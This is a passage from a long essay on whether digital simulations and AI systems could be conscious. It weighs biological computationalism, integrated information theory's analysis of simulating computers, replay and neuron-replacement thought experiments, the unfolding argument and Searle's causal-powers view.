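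Their remaining argument applies to any software. A living cell constantly works to keep itself alive, and processes at one level of its organization affect processes at others. One of their examples is the Krebs cycle, part of the chemistry by which cells get energy from food. Models of neural circuits leave this out, which is reasonable if consciousness arises from interactions between neurons, but nobody knows whether it does. Aru and his coauthors stop short of saying that only living things can be conscious. The LessWrong essay *How in the world are we ever supposed to know if machines* goes further and calls biology the most plausible permanent barrier to conscious AI.

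One reply is that a modeler could add the missing chemistry, since there are equations for metabolism as well as for membranes. A critic who still objects must mean that simulated metabolism isn't real metabolism, which is no longer an objection about the cell's complexity. An anesthetized mouse's neurons are also alive, maintain themselves and run the Krebs cycle, so life is not enough for consciousness. According to the dendritic theory, anesthesia changes whether two ends of a cell affect each other, which a program can represent. Life could still be necessary, but the anesthesia experiments give no reason to think so. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a reply to Anil Seth, that most of the properties Seth connects with life might not be unique to living systems.

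In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Aru tried to say more exactly what biology contributes. Their position, biological computationalism, is that brains compute in a way that can't be separated from their physical makeup. In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic gives three criteria. The system has to combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous ones, such as electric fields. Its activity at each scale must depend on activity at the others. And its structure and activity must shape each other, largely because energy is scarce. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* describes the mixing of scales as a way for the brain to save energy.

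A conventional computer fails these criteria because its designers deliberately made the software independent of the circuits, so the same program gives the same results on different chips. As Research in Estonia (2026) summarizes the view, people who want synthetic consciousness should look for the right kind of "computing matter" rather than the right program. Milinkovic doesn't rule out building synthetic consciousness and calls the three criteria "at best necessary".

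The evidence for the criteria is mixed. Milinkovic and colleagues measured how closely large-scale brain activity depends on small-scale activity, and found that it depends more closely in waking than under propofol or xenon. But the measure was also lower in REM sleep than in waking, even though people often dream vividly in REM sleep. If it tracked experience, REM sleep should probably have scored closer to waking. Because it measures activity, researchers could also calculate it for a simulation.

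The blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) credits an objection to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. The body does many other things with the same wet, continuous, energy-limited cells, including controlling its muscles, yet nobody concludes that a robot can't really control its limbs. The objection asks for a reason to treat consciousness differently. A biological computationalist can answer that we judge motor control by its results, and experience may not be a result of that kind. This answer is coherent, but it assumes the point in dispute.

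The contrast between continuous and discrete is also not very sharp. A standard 64-bit number can store a voltage of −70 millivolts to within about a hundred-trillionth of a millivolt, far below the random fluctuations in any real membrane. The time steps are coarser, but a modeler can shorten them. So if continuity matters, it must matter for some reason other than its effect on what the neurons do.

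Farisco and colleagues take a position between the two readings. Jean-Pierre Changeux, one of the three, also helped build the ignition model in the table. The three use the brain's mechanisms as a benchmark but explicitly don't claim that an artificial system needs them. They think nobody can replicate human consciousness with AI at present, and compare the problem to making life in a test tube, since biologists know all the molecular parts of the simplest organisms but have never assembled a living one from them. They also accept that a machine might have some other, very different form of consciousness, and want researchers to say which form they mean.

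This is sensible advice, but it weakens the benchmark. If other forms of consciousness are possible, a low score in the table means only that the model is unlike a mammal. The test-tube comparison shows that the task is hard, which a functionalist can accept.

### A toy that ticks every box

Nobody has published a model with six clear passes, but building one wouldn't take a supercomputer. It could start with two copies of the 190-neuron Whyte network, one serving as a lower cortical area and the other as a higher one. The lower area would excite the cell bodies of the higher area, which would send feedback to the lower area's tufts. Each area would also have ten relay cells, connected in both directions. This toy model would have 400 neurons and 580 voltages, because each of its 180 layer 5 cells has two compartments.

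For arousal, add a quantity *a* between 0 and 1 that falls as the network tires and recovers when it is quiet. The Whyte model already has a variable *g* that sets how likely a signal is to pass between soma and tuft. Replace it with

$$p = a\,g$$

With *g* at 0.88, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.4 cuts the chance that both steps succeed from 77% to about 12%, again assuming the steps are independent. The toy model decouples and returns to its waking state by itself, and it would run on a laptop.

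If a full score is sufficient for consciousness on the functional reading, this toy program is conscious. Few functionalists would accept that, and they have some reasonable replies. They can say that the mechanism may be necessary but not sufficient, as Whyte and colleagues say of their loop. They can also reply that the program's "context" is only current arriving at the tufts. The program has no expectations or memories for the tufts to bring in, so its cells don't really play the role the theory gives them.

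Tononi and Edelman's requirement of many possible states, which the checklist leaves out, is another way to exclude the toy model. If each area can represent one of 90 orientations, it holds about 6.5 bits of information, and the two areas together hold at most 13. But a functionalist who relies on this requirement has to say roughly how many states would be enough, and making the ring larger would only add finer distinctions between tilted lines.

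The biological reading rules out the toy, but for a reason that would also rule out a perfect simulation of a human brain. A better test of that reading is a version of the toy built from living cells: 400 cultured neurons in a dish, with the same connections and responses. They would metabolize, mix spikes with continuous voltages, and meet every condition on the checklist, yet most people would doubt that the dish is conscious. So the biological reading also needs a condition beyond the checklist and living tissue, and its defenders haven't specified theirs any more precisely than the functionalists have.

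### Playing a brain back to itself

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, describe a thought experiment that separates what neurons do from why they do it. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every spike in her brain. The experimenters then go through three steps:

1. They play the recording back into the same neurons. An electrode controls each cell's voltage and overrides everything else that would affect it. Every neuron fires exactly as before, and she presses the button.
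2. They block all the synapses in her brain and play the recording again. The electrodes were already overriding the synapses, so the firing doesn't change.
3. They cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and play the recording into both pieces. Further cuts would eventually leave single neurons scattered about, all firing on schedule.

Someone who thinks that firing causes consciousness has trouble saying at which step the subject stops seeing green. If she sees green in the first step, it's hard to explain why disconnecting synapses that were having no effect would change that. But few people will believe that scattered neurons see green. It's also uncomfortable to deny that she sees green in the first step, because her neurons fire just as they did when she really saw the light.

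Comparison with the heart makes the puzzle sharper. If someone played recorded activity back into every heart muscle cell, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer triggered one another.

Gidon and colleagues admit that their dendritic integration theory doesn't settle whether the brain is conscious. The electrodes control the cell bodies, so the tufts can't influence them, as in an anesthetized brain. Yet the cells fire as they would if the tufts were working normally. Anesthesia removes both the normal firing and the coupling between tufts and cell bodies, so experiments with anesthetics can't show which of them matters for consciousness.

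The biological reading does no better. The living tissue stays intact through the first two steps, so a theory that requires only the right material gives no reason to think the woman has lost consciousness by then. John Searle's version requires the material's "causal powers", so its answer depends on which powers he means. Integrated information theory, however, clearly implies that she loses consciousness in the first step.

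Functionalists, too, might answer that her brain is no longer processing the light during the replay, because the neurons would fire in the same way whatever she was looking at. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) challenge this answer in *Does neural computation feel like something?* with a small simulation of five model neurons and two inputs. Green light turns on both inputs and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light turns on only one input and makes a single neuron fire. They recorded the response to green, then replayed it with a device that compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only to correct a difference.

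When they showed the network red light during the replay, the device supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the device injected nothing, and the neurons drove one another as they would have without it. Even so, the network could no longer have responded differently to another color. A functionalist who says that the ability to respond differently is essential has to accept that a device that does nothing can change or abolish an experience.

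Some functionalists may be willing to accept that. A car with its steering locked drives normally along a straight road, but it can't turn. The comparison works if consciousness depends partly on what a system could do, but not if it depends only on what is happening at the time. Most people's intuitions probably favor the second view.

Replay can actually be carried out with a simulation. Saving the toy model's 580 voltages every tenth of a millisecond, at four bytes each, takes about 23 megabytes per second of simulated activity. A second program could read the file and set each voltage to its stored value without solving any membrane equations. It would produce the same spikes, bursts and lasting activity, so nobody could tell the two programs apart from plots of their activity. An extra pulse to one tuft would change the original's later activity but not the playback's. A functionalist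 who requires the right responses to other inputs would therefore say that only the original might be conscious, while someone who accepts the biological reading would say that neither is.

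## Whether a digital simulation is conscious if causal structure is what matters

According to integrated information theory, neither the 400-neuron toy network nor its playback would be conscious on an ordinary laptop, and the lack of living tissue has nothing to do with it. The theory ties consciousness to the way the parts of a physical system affect one another, and a laptop's parts do this in much the same way whichever program it runs. The argument against simulated brains goes like this:

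1. Every experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a physical system, one with more integrated cause-effect power than any system that overlaps with it.
2. Only physical units have this power, so what counts is how the hardware's units affect one another.
3. The units of a conventional computer don't affect one another as the neurons they simulate do.
4. A computer could therefore simulate a person's cortex and thalamus perfectly without having that person's experience.

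The first premise comes from reflection on experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list five properties that they think every experience has: it exists for its subject, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They work out what a physical system must be like to account for each property. For example, nobody experiences the left half of a room separately from the right half, so they infer that the system must have effects as a whole that its parts would not have separately. They call this step an inference to a good explanation, which is weaker than a proof. Someone could agree that experience is unified and still doubt that its physical basis must be unified in the same sense.

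### Cutting a two-unit system

To measure how integrated a system is, cut it and see what changes. Take two on-off units, A and B, each of which copies the other at every step. Both are on now, so both will certainly be on at the next step. Now cut the wire from A to B and let a coin toss decide B's next state. The chance that both will be on falls to one half, and the theory scores the loss as

$$\varphi = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}} = 1 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.5} = 1$$

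where p is the probability of the effect in the intact system and p_cut is its probability after the cut. Cutting the other wire costs the same, so nobody can divide this pair without losing something.

Suppose instead that A keeps its own state and only B copies the other. No wire runs from B to A, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and the loss is zero. The pair therefore counts as two separate things. If A were a thalamic cell and B a cortical one, the first pair would be a thalamocortical loop, and the second would have only the connection from thalamus to cortex.

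The full calculation covers causes as well as effects and uses the cut that makes the least difference. The result, φ_s, determines the boundary of a conscious system. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyze, two of the units together score 0.17, while one of them alone scores 0.04 and all three score 0.13. The pair has the highest φ_s, so the boundary falls around it and the third unit is part of its surroundings.

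A second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness the winning system has. It is the sum of the integrated cause-effect power of the system's subsets and of the overlaps between them. Four units have 15 subsets, which can combine in more than 32,000 ways, so Φ can be large even for a tiny system. The number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of units that Φ is impossible to compute exactly for more than a handful of them.

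### The 117-unit computer

Findlay and colleagues therefore tested the third premise on a very small target system of four on-off units, P, Q, R and S, with feedback among them. The computer that simulates it has 117 units in a conventional layout. Registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and a stored program specifies what each state leads to. A switching circuit, the multiplexer, combines the two to get the next state, and a clock controls when the registers change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but its registers reproduce the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

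Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) compare a target system with a computer that simulates it in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. The target forms a single integrated system with a Φ of 391.25 ibits, the theory's unit. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and breaks up into 24 small systems, none with a Φ above 6.

The researchers then had the computer simulate a different target, four units that follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. This target had a very different cause-effect structure from the first, but the computer still broke up into small, simple systems. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units, such as whole registers, didn't reproduce the target's structure either. The groupings that the theory allows didn't match the simulated units, and the bottlenecks in the design still prevented a highly integrated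 whole.

Marshall and colleagues extend the result to brains by pointing out that the same design can be scaled up to simulate a system of any size. A larger version would keep the features that fragment the small one. They argue from the computer's layout, since nobody has calculated Φ for a brain simulation.

The small computer differs from a real brain simulation in two relevant ways, the first of which is its algorithm. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, observe that the computer and its target have the same behavior but different algorithms. A functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters can therefore accept the whole analysis. The computer uses a stored table of which state follows each of the target's 16 states. For the 190 neurons of the Whyte model, such a table would need about 10⁵⁷ rows even if each neuron were only on or off. Brain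 simulators instead calculate each neuron's next state from its inputs, which is closer to what neurons do.

The small computer also sends every update through one multiplexer, whereas in the largest whole-cortex run on Fugaku, each processor core simulated only one or two neurons. Each core is still a conventional processor with its own bottlenecks, so the theory would probably imply the same conclusion.

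### Why the program doesn't count

Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch had already reached this conclusion in *Consciousness* (2014). They argued that a simulated brain is only virtual, just as a simulated giant star doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer itself is real, so it could have some consciousness. But each of its circuit elements connects to only a few others, so they suspected that the computer would break up into many tiny systems, each lasting about one tick of its clock.

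In a neuron, the voltage difference between a dendrite and the soma drives a current between them. In a simulation, this interaction is "virtual" in the sense that the two voltages are numbers in memory, and neither acts directly on the other. The processor fetches both, calculates the current and writes new numbers back, which is the same kind of thing it would do for a weather forecast.

One could object that the numbers do have effects, since changing the dendrite's voltage in memory may make the simulated soma fire. But under the theory, several small parts count as one unit only if they are themselves integrated. Otherwise, as Albantakis and colleagues put it, one could "make something out of nothing". A voltage might occupy 64 memory cells that don't affect one another, so by this rule it would not be a unit.

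### Which units count

Kanai and Ma argue that this analysis brings in an outsider's point of view, because it starts by classifying the machine as a digital computer and taking the hardware elements as its units. From the system's own perspective, they say, a unit might be a mixture of many hardware variables, and such units might better capture the system's organization.

Kanai and Ma also question exclusion, the theory's principle that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. Without exclusion, a simulated brain might have experiences at its own coarse scale, regardless of what happened among the transistors. They claim only that the case against simulated consciousness depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false.

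I think dropping exclusion isn't enough to make a simulation conscious under integrated information theory. It would allow a second conscious system in the machine, but that system would still have to be integrated, and under the theory's present rules the simulated neurons don't qualify as units. Exclusion is still reasonable to question. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the theory, but in *Integrated information theory* they single out exclusion as the one basic property of experience that isn't obvious from introspection.

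Barrett and colleagues raise the more basic problem that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems. The formula requires the system's present state to fix the probabilities of its next state at every scale the theory considers. Many descriptions of a brain don't meet this condition. For instance, if a neuron is described only as "firing" or "silent", its chance of firing next also depends on how much it has fired recently. The formula also starts by treating all states as equally likely, which makes no sense for a continuous voltage with no fixed limit. Nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues regard the measures used on brain recordings, including the perturbational complexity index, as proxies for Φ rather than approximations of it.

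If they are right, the third premise compares two undefined values. A defender could answer that showing a system is not integrated is easier than calculating how integrated it is, since one cut that changes nothing is enough. That helps with the computer at the scale of its circuits, but the theory also requires checking every other scale, and the brain's value is still undefined.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

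In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to their inputs exactly as the neurons did. The person's behavior never changes, including what they say about their experience. If the resulting silicon brain feels nothing, the experience must have faded along the way or vanished at a single replacement. In the first case, someone with almost no color experience would go on sincerely describing bright red. In the second, replacing one neuron would end a person's experience entirely. Chalmers found both hard to believe and concluded that the experience would stay the same.

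He also imagined a silicon backup for one part of the brain, with a switch between the original part and the backup. If the backup produced a different experience, flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience from red to blue and back again without the person noticing.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses the gradual replacement argument against integrated information theory. A defender of the theory can accept the strange result that a person's experience would fade without their noticing. What people say and notice depends on what their brains do, and the replacement preserves all of that, so we should expect them not to notice a change. This reply is consistent, but it is awkward for a theory that starts from the certainty of one's own experience, because the fading person would be just as certain and yet wrong about how much they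 experience.

Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it shows only that a brain made of chips would be conscious, since each chip replaces one neuron and keeps its connections. Simulating the brain on an ordinary computer would also require moving the chips' work onto shared processors and replacing their wires with entries in memory. The person's behavior would still not change, so Chalmers's reasoning should apply again. But the physical organization that matters under the theory changes most at this stage, so a defender of the theory could accept that the chip brain is conscious while denying that the computer is.

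### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that nobody could test a theory of this kind. A circuit with feedback can report whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses by remembering its last answer and changing it when a pulse arrives. A circuit without feedback could give the same answers for 20 steps by keeping each step's input on a separate wire and combining them all. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) states more generally that a network with no feedback and a Φ of zero can reproduce the input-output behavior of any conscious system with feedback.

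If researchers could unfold a person's brain in this way, it would still produce the report "I see red", but the theory would imply that it saw nothing. An experiment that relies on reports could never show whether the report or the theory was right.

*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) extends this problem to any theory that predicts experience from what happens inside a system, because researchers could in principle replace the inside with something else that gives the same reports. Theories that avoid this by tying experience directly to behavior have the opposite problem, because a report could never contradict them. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes theories as having little room to avoid both problems.

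*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) argues in reply that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults can check their reports against what they experience, and nobody could do this for the unfolded system. Researchers can therefore test the theory on people and then apply it elsewhere. For example, it predicts that changing connections within the conscious part of the brain will change experience even if activity stays the same, and that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could have fired.

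I find this a good reply for experiments on people but a weaker one for computers. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a "weak" version of the theory, which looks for correlates of consciousness in particular situations, from a "strong" version, which identifies experience with the theory's formal quantities everywhere. They note that the results on magnetic pulses in waking and sleep fit the weak version just as well, and arguably global workspace theory too, but the conclusion about simulated brains depends on the strong version. A successful test with silent neurons would be more distinctive evidence, but a theory that is right about human brains could still be wrong about what they have in common with machines.

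### The conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that integrated information theory implies that some very simple systems are conscious. A flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbors, has a Φ that grows without limit as gates are added, even if every gate is off. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce an example of a six-unit lattice with a Φ of 11,452 ibits, about 29 times that of the system that Findlay and colleagues simulated. The theory therefore implies that a big enough grid would be more conscious than a person, and that a perfect simulation of a person might have almost no consciousness.

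Barrett and colleagues answer that a high Φ alone shouldn't count as "more consciousness". They would also look at how much the experience varies over time and how complex its structure is. An inactive grid never changes, and according to the theory it would experience only empty space, without even the passage of time. They conclude that the grid has only a minimal kind of consciousness, however large it is.

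That makes the result less absurd, but it changes the theory, because Albantakis and colleagues say that Φ corresponds to the quantity of consciousness. The grid also still has an experience. In 2025, critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" objected to the theory's panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere. Barrett and colleagues agree that the theory implies a form of panpsychism, in which nearly all matter belongs to systems with at most a trace of experience, but they don't consider this a serious problem.

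Albantakis points out that every complete theory has a simplest system that meets its conditions. Adding a minimum size just to exclude an embarrassing case would be arbitrary. Functionalists face the same problem, since the toy network met every condition on the checklist with 400 neurons. But unlike the grid, which does nothing, their embarrassing cases at least do something that resembles perception.

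### Chips that copy the wiring

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical structure. The objection from integrated information theory concerns the physical structure of conventional computers, but it doesn't rule out silicon. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and their connections, might meet the theory's requirements for consciousness when a conventional computer does not, even if both run the same model and produce the same spikes.

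Calling a machine neuromorphic doesn't establish that it has the right causal structure, though. SpiNNaker, the neuromorphic machine that Bhattacharya and colleagues used for their thalamocortical circuit, consists of many small conventional processors, so under the theory it would probably count as an ordinary computer. BrainScaleS, a European system that Marshall and colleagues mention as a possible test platform, has physical circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons. In such a chip, one model neuron's voltage can physically raise or lower another's. How the spikes travel also matters, because a shared channel between neurons could bring back the bottleneck.

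Marshall and colleagues propose to build a model of a neuromorphic computer, program it to imitate a small target system, and compare the cause-effect structures of the two. They describe three possible results. The computer might have no significant structure, a rich one that matches the target's, or a rich one unrelated to what it is simulating. In the last case, a computer running a model of visual cortex might be conscious, but its experience would have nothing to do with the picture it was processing.

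The calculation will be hard because researchers can't use the shortcuts that bottlenecks allowed in the 117-unit computer. Marshall and colleagues hope to develop approximations and check them on systems small enough to solve exactly. They also want to add randomness to both the chip and the target, since recent work on the theory makes it essential that a system has real alternatives open to it. The original four-unit target was deterministic, so researchers may need to recheck its score.

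### Searle's causal powers

John Searle also denied that simulating a brain is enough for consciousness. He regarded consciousness as a biological feature of the brain, like digestion in the stomach. A program can simulate every chemical reaction in a stomach without digesting any food, because digestion requires real acids and enzymes. Searle argued that a simulated brain likewise lacks the causal powers by which real neurons produce experience.

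In Searle's best-known argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them, so Searle concluded that following formal rules doesn't produce understanding. Kanai and Ma accept this for rule-following alone. But they say that if the whole room had the same internal causal organization as someone who understands Chinese, a critic would have to explain what was still missing.

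Searle and the defenders of integrated information theory mean different things by "causal powers". For Searle, these powers come from the brain's biology, down to its chemistry, and a machine would need equivalent ones to be conscious, though he never specified which they were. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* develops a more recent view of this kind, centered on the living body. Integrated information theory defines causal power mathematically, whatever the system is made of.

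Integrated information theory and Searle's view give the same answer for Fugaku but could differ on a neuromorphic chip. According to integrated information theory, a chip with the same cause-effect structure as a waking cortex would be conscious in the same way as the animal. On Searle's view, the chip would also need the causal powers of the brain's chemistry, which it would lack if it copied only the wiring and voltages.
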